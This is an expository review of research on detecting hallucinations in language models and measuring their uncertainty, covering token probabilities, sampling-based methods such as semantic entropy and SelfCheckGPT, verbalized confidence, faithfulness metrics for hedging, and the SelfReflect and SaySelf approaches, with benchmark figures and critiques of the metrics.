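Token probabilities take the least extra computation of any signal, for anyone who can get them, because the model already computes them. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) scored sentences by the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is a token's probability, and by the largest single value. If the two tokens of "1961" have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.61, their values are 0.02 and 0.49, so the average is 0.26 and the maximum is 0.49. In a sentence with eight other nearly certain tokens, the average drops to about 0.05 but the maximum stays at 0.49. The maximum is therefore better at finding one doubtful detail in a fluent sentence, though it also rises when the choice of words is unusual.

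Manakul and colleagues' detector, SelfCheckGPT, needs only text. The model writes 20 more passages on the same subject, and a language model judges whether each passage supports each sentence of the original. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence that gives the architect's birth year as 1958 would get a high score, because most of the other passages would contradict it.

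Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people and other Wikipedia subjects. Of the sentences in these passages, 73% contained an error, so random guessing would score 73 on their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the better of the two token-probability scores. Probabilities from another model, LLaMA-30B, did worse still. Detecting errors was much harder in passages that were not entirely made up. On serious errors in those passages, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random guessing.

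A typical passage had eight sentences, so the full method needs 20 extra passages and 160 judgments. Two changes reduce the computation. A small model trained to detect contradictions scored 92.5 when it replaced the large one, and four samples ranked whole passages nearly as well as 20. Comparing the sentences with a reliable source worked better than comparing them with the model's own text. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of the passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

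A third approach aims to keep the benefit of sampling without generating several answers to every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's activations during a single answer. This training requires no answer key. Probes also work, slightly less accurately, on the activations just before the first word of the answer, so software could decide to search the web before the model writes anything.

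To check that the probe responded to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, these probes separated right from wrong answers less well than full sampling but better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and answer length.

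| Method | Access needed | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text | A few tokens, or one more call |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Text (discrete variant) or token probabilities | About ten more answers, plus the comparisons between them |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | Up to 20 more passages, plus a check of every sentence against each |
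| Semantic entropy probe | Internal activations | Almost none, once trained |

For a closed model, the realistic choice is usually between asking for a confidence and paying for samples.

### False answers that repeat every time

Sampling misses a false answer that the model gives every time, such as a wrong birth year learned from a widely copied web page. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect such errors, but users will still encounter them.

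Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve, sampling misses a larger share of their remaining errors. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which produces less variety than Farquhar's temperature of 1, so some of the self-consistent errors might have varied at the higher setting.

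They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models and two sets of questions. These are the ranges of AUROC:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
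| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because some right answers vary a little and so look less certain than the repeated errors. The other detectors' results are more informative. Token probability was often close to chance, so the signal that takes the least compute can't serve as a backup for sampling. Probes kept a good part of their accuracy, so the activations contain some trace of these errors.

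Adding a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's activations contributes to the combined score. Part of the gain may come from consulting a model that knows more. When the second model was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination ignored the first model's activations. Users of closed models could use this setup because the second model needs only the text of the answer, but someone still has to train its probe on answers marked right or wrong.

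### What 0.90 nats leaves out

A semantic entropy score is of little use to the person who asked the question, even when it detects a real problem. An entropy of 0.90 is not a probability of being wrong, and the highest possible value changes with the number of samples. A developer can choose a threshold by testing the detector on questions with known answers, then have the system show a warning or search for a source when the entropy exceeds it. With an AUROC near 0.79, the threshold will also flag many correct answers, which a system that refuses to answer flagged questions will withhold.

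The score also leaves out the competing answers, such as 1964, and doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or an ambiguous question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue more generally that confidence scores help a user decide when to believe an answer but give no evidence for it. Methods such as SelfReflect and SaySelf are meant to describe the content of the samples in sentences.

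### The three signals on the same medical questions

Detectors tested in separate papers are hard to compare because the questions and models differ. In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues compared token probability, sampling and verbalized confidence on the same questions in spring 2024. They used four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B) and 723 patient cases from medical exams, a medical journal and a set written for the study. The models answered in free text, and at least two doctors marked each answer.

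Savage and colleagues computed the average and minimum token probability over each answer. For verbalized confidence, they sent the question and answer back to the model and asked for a score from 0 to 100. For sampling, they ran each question 15 times and measured agreement either by having GPT-4 count the answers that matched the most common one or by using software to convert the answers into vectors and compute their similarity.

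Sampling usually separated right from wrong answers best. Its highest AUROC on diagnosis questions was 0.79 for GPT-4, 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.68 for Llama 3. On treatment questions it was 0.71 for GPT-4, but only 0.56 for Llama 2, hardly better than chance. The exceptions were Llama 3 on diagnosis, where verbalized confidence was best, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probability was best. Treatment questions may be harder because several options can be reasonable while the answer key accepts only one.

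In each family, the newer model did better with verbalized confidence than with token probability, and the opposite was true of the older one. Two families are a small sample, but the change is consistent with other tests, in which recent models also stated their confidence better.

The way agreement is measured strongly affects calibration. Vector similarity gave the highest AUROC, but nearly all its values lay between 0.8 and 1.0, even for answers that were often wrong, so a doctor who read them as probabilities would be badly misled. Counting matching answers with GPT-4 was slightly worse for ranking, but its values were much closer to how often the answers were correct. Verbalized confidence was nearly always too high. Savage and colleagues found token probability well calibrated in GPT-3.5, the only model where it separated right answers from wrong ones well enough for them to check.

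Agreement among sampled answers doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this agreement to measure the confidence of o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult clinical problems. The models were overconfident by this measure too, because they kept giving the same wrong answers. Stated confidence varies a good deal between newer models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, which also used medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in calibration and third in accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 ranked fifth in calibration and second in accuracy.

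### Adding stated confidence to agreement

Sampling can be combined with stated confidence by having each run end with a percentage. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested this combination on 17 tasks, using three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The combined score is the average of the majority answer's share of the samples and the mean confidence stated in the runs that gave that answer. If the six runs that answered 1961 stated 90% on average, the score in the architect example would be (0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

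The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks.

| Signal | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, two runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
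| Both combined, eight runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Adding the model's stated confidence to agreement across eight runs raised the AUROC by 0.090 in mathematics, 0.065 in the other sciences and 0.057 in the humanities group. On average, two runs with both signals did better than eight runs with either one. This saves a lot of money with reasoning models, because each run includes a long chain of thought.

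The gain at two runs comes from using stated confidence to break ties. Two answers either match or differ, so agreement can take only two values and leaves most questions tied. With eight runs there are fewer ties, but all the questions on which the model gives the same answer every time still share the top score. Stated confidence is the only part of the combined score that can separate the right answers in that group from the repeated errors, and it can do so only if the model states lower confidence in the errors. On law questions it contributed little, raising the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.681.

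Stated confidence also beat agreement at equal numbers of runs, the reverse of what Savage and colleagues mostly found. One likely reason is that a reasoning model already tries and discards several answers within a single run, so its runs disagree less. In one of the three models, agreement was a weaker signal with long reasoning than with short. The type of question may also matter, since most of the 17 tasks were multiple-choice and Savage's cases were not. The stated percentage may therefore add less to a detector for free-text answers.

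Another combination does without repeated runs. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) takes the written reasoning from a single run and computes the ratio of hedging to checking in it. A chain of thought full of "maybe" that never verifies anything gets a high ratio, which counts against the answer. The method puts this ratio and the stated confidence on a common scale and adds them:

score = z(−ratio) + z(stated confidence)

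Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the batch of questions. Computing the score takes almost no computation beyond generating the answer, but it requires access to the reasoning text. Because the score is relative to the batch, it can rank answers for checking, but it can't show a user with only one question how likely 1961 is to be right.

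## Do hedging words match the model's own uncertainty? The Yona study

A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's own confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed scoring this match by comparing the wording with the model's repeated answers.

### From a sentence to a score

The method has four steps.

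1. A judge model, Gemini Ultra, splits the response into assertions. "He was an architect, and I think he was born in 1961" contains two.
2. The judge scores each assertion's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give to its being true, going by the wording alone. In the judge's instructions, an example that begins "I think" gets 0.8, and an "either … or" answer gets 0.5.
3. The model under test answers the question 20 more times, and the judge checks whether each new answer contradicts the assertion. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the share of answers that do.
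4. The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores over its N assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

In the architect example, four of the ten answers contradict 1961, so the model's confidence in that year is 0.6. "He was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of 1, which leaves a gap of 0.4 and a score of 0.6. A hedge with a decisiveness of 0.6, perhaps "He was probably born in 1961", scores 1. Too much hedging lowers the score as much as too little, so a very doubtful sentence with a decisiveness of 0.2 also scores 0.6. The unhedged "He was born in 1958" scores only 0.1.

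Averaging over assertions can hide a misleading one in a longer answer. "He was an architect, born in 1961" scores 0.8 if the model is certain of his profession, although the year is just as misleading as before. Yona and colleagues mostly avoided this by testing short answers with one assertion each.

Checking for contradictions is more lenient than the grouping used for semantic entropy. In the BSkyB example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" fell into separate groups, but they don't contradict each other, so they would not lower the model's confidence under this check. Yona and colleagues chose it because models often add a detail in one answer and leave it out of the next.

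### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average of the faithfulness scores would favour models whose answers seldom vary. A model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence, so if its samples agree 95% of the time, it scores 0.95 without expressing any doubt.

Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness scores in each bin, and then average the ten bin scores with equal weight. A model that never hedges now scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and its average across all ten is 0.5. They treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording ignores its confidence.

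That baseline is too low. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness d, and its confidence covers the whole range evenly, then

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) ÷ 2

| Wording | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about everything | 1 | 0.50 |
| "I think" before everything | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Fifty-fifty about everything | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Any level from 0 to 1, at random | varies | 0.67 |
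| Matched to confidence | equals confidence | 1.00 |

A score of 0.7 can therefore mean that a model's words partly follow its confidence, or just that it hedges every answer. Telling these apart requires checking whether the model's answers become more decisive as its confidence rises.

### The models of 2024

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on questions with a single correct answer. One set, PopQA, asks about often obscure people, films and books, and the other, Natural Questions, consists of real user queries. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA:

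| Instruction | Gemini Nano | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Be less specific if unsure | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four examples | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

On Natural Questions, no combination scored above 0.59.

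With the plain instruction, the models never hedged, even when their samples disagreed. When told to hedge, they did so somewhat more often, but their decisiveness was only weakly linked to their confidence. They hedged some answers that stayed the same from run to run and flatly stated some that changed. A general softening of its language may therefore explain much of Gemini Ultra's score of 0.70. Adding examples helped GPT-4 but lowered Gemini Ultra's score by 0.17.

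Asking a model to hedge sometimes changed its answer as well as its wording. One model, asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, first named Harold Pinter without a hedge. When instructed to hedge, it answered "probably" Alex van Warmerdam.

The scores also leave out replies that gave no answer, which rose from 1% of replies with the plain instruction to 10% with the hedging instruction. Declining to answer may have been the best way to express doubt on the hardest questions.

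The judge is another weak point. Yona and colleagues found that its average scores for common hedges generally agreed with a survey of how people read them. But when Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) added hedges to 300 answers in *MetaFaith*, scores from the 2024 setup had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings. With a new judge and new instructions, the correlation was 0.67. The 2024 scores for hedged answers are therefore doubtful, since they depend on telling one hedge from another. The finding that models did not hedge unless asked is much more reliable, because the judge only had to detect that there was no hedge.

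### MetaFaith: raising the score with a prompt

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science. When the prompt didn't ask for hedges, each model's average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several short prompts for each dataset, it was between 0.50 and 0.62, and the wording of the request made little difference. More elaborate strategies, such as step-by-step instructions, personas or permission to use filler words, added at most 0.08 to a model's average.

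Some individual scores are too low to reflect wording alone. A model that sounded certain when it was unsure and unsure when it was certain would still score about 0.25 if its answers covered all confidence levels, so lower scores are possible only when some levels are missing. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.00 on a hallucination dataset when it was not asked to hedge. The same problem affects the paper's claim that methods for improving factual calibration harm faithfulness, because one of those methods had scores of 0.10 to 0.17.

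MetaFaith is a way of writing prompts, so it doesn't require training the model or having access to its weights. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a system instruction that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. The table shows the cMFG scores on PopQA with instructions written by GPT-4o, including a version without the description of the model's self-knowledge.

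| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples added | Self-knowledge described too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

In three of the four models, the hedging examples alone produced two-thirds or more of the gain. The highest score was 0.75, which a model would also get by sounding fifty-fifty about everything. cMFG can't show whether the prompts taught the models where to hedge or mostly made them hedge more. Human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time, but they may have liked the style of the hedges rather than their placement.

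### Newer models and written reasoning

Frontier models were still far from faithful in mid-2026. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them with MetaFaith prompts on ten datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. Yona and colleagues, in their 2026 position paper, wrote that the leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model could reach most of that range by putting "I think" before everything it says.

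Training worked better than prompting. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained small models to write a confidence figure after each sentence. They mainly rewarded figures close to the model's intrinsic confidence, which they estimated from repeated samples. They also gave good answers more weight if the model had correctly predicted how closely its figures would match that confidence. A second model then turned the figures into hedges. After this training on 2,000 PopQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.82 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 after an earlier method, fine-tuning on hedged answers.

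Hedging everything equally probably doesn't explain this result, because on PopQA the trained models' figures matched their confidence about as well at low levels as at high ones. However, the trained model supplies only the numbers and the second model adds the hedges, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to choose the right words by itself.

These scores use a revised measure, cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence that a model shows. This avoids empty bins, but it also lets a model whose confidence hardly varies score well with one fixed tone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely example. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an average confidence of 0.943 and a decisiveness of 0.974. It scored 0.914, higher than any of the specially trained models, by sounding almost certain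 throughout.

Gani and colleagues scored, step by step, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. They compared ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level questions, this training cut the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained model wrote more phrases of hesitation and self-correction, so a reader who takes "wait, maybe" in a chain of thought as a sign of real doubt could be mistaken. MetaFaith-style prompts made almost no difference to the faithfulness of reasoning models.

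The result depends heavily on how one measures intrinsic confidence. Gani and colleagues used three estimates for the same texts. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence based on sampling. For the sampling estimate, they restarted the reasoning at a given step and counted how many of ten continuations were consistent with the original. Nobody has shown which estimate measures the model's "real" uncertainty, if there is just one. A low faithfulness score could therefore mean that the words are wrong or that the score is based on the wrong signal.

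### A private meaning for "perhaps"

The measures so far depend on hedges having their usual meaning. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it gives nine times out of ten when asked the same question repeatedly. That would be odd but harmless if the model did it consistently, because users or software could learn how the model uses the word.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each of 13 models uses a given hedge at a consistent level of confidence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it. They then measured how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

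Predicting a model's confidence from the average for each hedge worked fairly well within one dataset, where GPT-5's average error was 0.11. The error rose to 0.26 when the average came from one dataset and the new sentences from another. Someone who had learned what GPT-5 means by "perhaps" in trivia answers would misread it in mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence differed very little from one hedge to another, so its confidence was easy to predict and its choice of hedge carried little information.

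Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the options. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. With these two models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but much less from which hedge it is.

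A metacognitive prompt like MetaFaith's did not help. In all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on, the confidence levels behind different hedges moved closer together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the average to 13%. This fits the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by making every answer sound less certain.

### Finding words for a number that is already known

Models could fail at hedging because they have no usable estimate of their uncertainty, or because they cannot put an estimate into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only the second possibility, by giving nine models the output of a simulated forecast, for example 100 estimates of the probability of a flood. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of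 seven for how certain the forecast was.

The score measured how closely the order of the phrases followed the order of the numbers, with a penalty for phrases a model never used. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases were on average only 8 percentage points from the midpoints of ranges set by experts. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. On the certainty of the forecast, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. All the models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain".

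Giving the models the summary figures directly did not raise their scores, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the wording step. The test itself partly explains the low scores on the certainty of the forecast. Even in the most scattered forecasts, the estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a careful person would be unlikely to call any of them "completely uncertain". A model that sensibly avoided the phrase lost points. When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

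For a question like the architect's birth year, the likelihood result matters more. GPT-5.4 can evidently find a suitable phrase for 60% when someone gives it that number. So a strong model probably has more trouble turning its own uncertainty into a number than putting the number into words. That would also explain why Liu, Caciularu and colleagues succeeded by training the numbers first and adding the hedges afterwards.

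### Hedges in seven languages

Nearly all of this research is in English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write hedged answers in seven languages. For 80 answers in each language, they asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have.

The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest expressions. A scale that fits English hedges could therefore give the wrong decisiveness in Japanese. But some of the differences may come from the phrases or the raters. Each language had its own phrases, which native speakers had not all checked beforehand, and at most ten raters.

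Terranova and colleagues then compared hedges with other signals of confidence in 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They converted each hedge into a probability using the ratings of similar phrases. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges, and stated percentages. Calibration was better in English than in every other language tested, although the difference from French was not statistically significant.

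Without the answer options, hedges had a lower calibration error than average token probability (0.490 against 0.537). Both errors are too large for either signal to be much use to a reader. Calibration improved with model size, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

### Faithful and wrong

Yona and colleagues compare a model's hedges with its confidence rather than with the accuracy of its answers, because models are often poor at telling which of their claims are false. To be calibrated, such a model would have to hedge every claim equally, like the model that always states 60%.

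The drawback is that a faithful model states its consistent errors without hedging. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident of it. A reply such as "I think so, but I'm really not sure" would be safer for the user, but they count it as a failure of truthfulness because it misrepresents the model's confidence.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well models' unprompted hedges mark their errors. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so someone who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three-quarters of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. The models were especially likely to err when a question left out necessary context. They attempted 471 answers to such questions, and 52%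 were wrong. Only 27 of those answers began by mentioning the missing context or stating an assumption.

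## Putting sampled disagreement into words: SelfReflect and SaySelf

A hedge or a high semantic entropy can warn the user that 1961 may be wrong, but neither mentions 1964. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested whether a model can describe the whole spread of its possible answers in one passage of text. For the architect, a good summary would be:

"The architect was most likely born in 1961 (about 60%), but it could also have been 1964 (30%) or possibly 1958 (10%)."

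### Scoring a summary with missing words

A good summary should let a reader predict the model's next answer as well as the samples themselves would. Statisticians call this property predictive sufficiency. If A stands for the sampled answers, S for the summary and B for one more answer from the same model, the condition is

p(B | A) = p(B | S)

"The architect was born in 1961" fails this test because a reader would expect the model to answer 1961 every time. "1961, 1964 or 1958" also fails, because a reader would expect each year equally often. A summary that added 1970, which the model never gives, would lead to wrong predictions too.

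Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is predictively sufficient exactly when it leads to the same predictions as the samples for every missing word in B. This gives them a practical way to score summaries.

1. The software samples 50 answers to a question, plus 50 more for testing.
2. It blanks out one word of a test answer, as in "The architect was born in ___". A judge model, Qwen2.5 7B, predicts the missing word from the summary.
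3. The judge predicts the same word again, this time from the 50 sampled answers.
4. The software measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and averages it over words, answers and questions. Lower is better.

The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least probability that has to move to turn one set of predictions into the other. Suppose the samples lead the judge to predict 1961, 1964 and 1958 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A summary that mentions only 1961 leads to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, so the distance is 0.4. For the summary with three equally likely years, it is 0.27. Average scores in the real test were around 0.1, probably because many missing words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

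To check the measure, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good and bad summaries of sampled answers. The measure rated the good summary better in 98.8% of pairs where the bad one had altered facts, and in 93.2% of pairs where the bad one only left out some possibilities or details. When a language model rated the summaries directly, it got only 47.3% of these harder pairs right, which is about chance. The measure agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

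The measure ignores length. A summary that pasted in all 50 answers would probably get an excellent score but be useless to read, so the length of the summaries also matters.

### Twenty models, with and without their samples

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models on 3,000 factual questions from three datasets. They compared a plain answer with three kinds of summary. For the first, the prompt asked the model to give all the possible answers and say which were more likely. For the second, the model reasoned about the possibilities before summarizing them. For the third, it summarized ten of its own sampled answers. The table gives scores in thousandths for six of the models.

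| Model | Plain answer | Unaided summary | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | – | 104 | 90 |

Without samples of their own answers to work from, most models described the spread of those answers no better than a single answer did, and often worse. A few small models improved slightly, by at most 0.002. With ten samples, 18 of the 20 models did better than a single answer, so the difficulty is not in writing the summary. In a separate comparison, people who summarized samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model itself scored 88.

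Qwen2.5 72B always gave the same answer on half of the questions, and in those cases a summary can hardly improve on a plain answer. But this doesn't explain why the unaided summaries failed, because they also did worse than plain answers on SimpleQA, a harder set where the model's answers all agreed on only 18% of questions. There, unaided summaries scored 99, plain answers 95, and summaries of ten samples 88 (lower is better).

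Models mostly went wrong by listing alternatives they would rarely give as answers. After reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possibilities for 85% of the questions where its sampled answers disagreed, but also for 67% of those where they agreed. On SimpleQA the figures were 88% and 91%, so a list of alternatives was not a sign of disagreement.

A user could still treat the alternatives in such a list as leads to check, but not as a report of the answers the model would give if asked again. On Natural Questions, one of the other sets, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning included the correct answer, compared with 71.3% of plain answers and 76.0% of summaries of samples.

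Kirchhof and colleagues also tried to train the ability into a model by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of samples. The model's scores improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same set, which suggests it had memorized the summaries.

### SaySelf: training a model to give a reason for doubt

An earlier paper, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reported more success with training. The team trained Mistral 7B to follow each answer with a reason for doubt and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

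1. Mistral answers each of 90,000 questions 100 times and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. Software groups similar responses and keeps one from each group.
3. A correct response becomes the training answer. Its confidence label is its group's share of the 100 responses, on a scale of 1 to 10. Questions with no correct response drop out.
4. GPT-4 compares the groups and explains in one to three sentences, written in the first person, why the model is uncertain. It must not mention that there were other responses or which one was correct.
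5. Fine-tuning teaches Mistral to write the answer, the reason and the confidence in a single reply.

If 60 of 100 responses gave 1961 and that year was correct, the training example might read: "1961. I am unsure of the year, and it may have been 1964. My confidence is 6." If 1964 were correct, the training answer would be 1964 with a confidence of 3, but the reason would still describe 1961 as more likely. The sample case in GPT-4's instructions has this problem, since the correct answer has a confidence of 6% but the reason describes a different answer as highly probable. A model trained on such examples could give one answer and then argue for another.

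Written reasoning is useful because it can show where the answers diverge. One question asked when the town with the Howard Centre was founded. Some responses put the centre in Letchworth and gave 1903, while others put it in Welwyn Garden City and gave 1920. In its reason, the trained model named both towns and favoured Letchworth. The centre is in Welwyn Garden City, so the model favoured the wrong town, but its reason showed the user which fact to look up, which a percentage could not have done.

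After fine-tuning, the confidence figures varied too little between right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training favours those with a high reward. The reward was

R = 1 − 2 × (correct − confidence)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the confidence is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With a confidence of 0.6, the reward is 0.68 for a right answer and 0.28 for a wrong one. If the model is right six times in ten, its average reward is 0.52 when it states 0.6 but only 0.28 when it states 0.95, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy.

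A wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns almost as much as a right answer with a confidence near 1, so this reward gives the model little incentive to answer correctly. Even so, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on three of the six test sets and lowered it only slightly on the other three.

### How good SaySelf's numbers and reasons are

SaySelf separated right from wrong answers better than six other methods, which included asking the model how confident it was, measuring agreement between samples, and three kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows the AUROC on each test set.

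| Question set | Best other method | SaySelf, fine-tuning only | Full SaySelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.716 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.611 |
| StrategyQA | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.607 |
| FEVER | 0.569 | 0.580 | 0.648 |
| HaluEval | 0.584 | 0.593 | 0.732 |
| ParaRel | 0.618 | 0.600 | 0.682 |

Most of the advantage over the other methods comes from reinforcement learning. But those methods may have been weak, since agreement between samples scored only 0.49 to 0.58 here, far below what sampling methods achieved in most of the tests described earlier.

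The calibration results are harder to interpret because the "ECE" that Xu and colleagues report averages the gap between confidence and outcome over single answers instead of bins. The perfectly calibrated model that always states 60% would score 0.48. SaySelf had the lowest score on every set, but its 0.356 on HotpotQA is about what a model with the same accuracy would get by always stating zero confidence (0.359). On HaluEval it scored 0.266, worse than the 0.158 it would have got by always stating full confidence. The AUROC is therefore better evidence that the training worked. SaySelf also stated lower confidence on questions that had no answer (0.50 on average, against 0.74 on answerable ones), a wider gap than for any other method.

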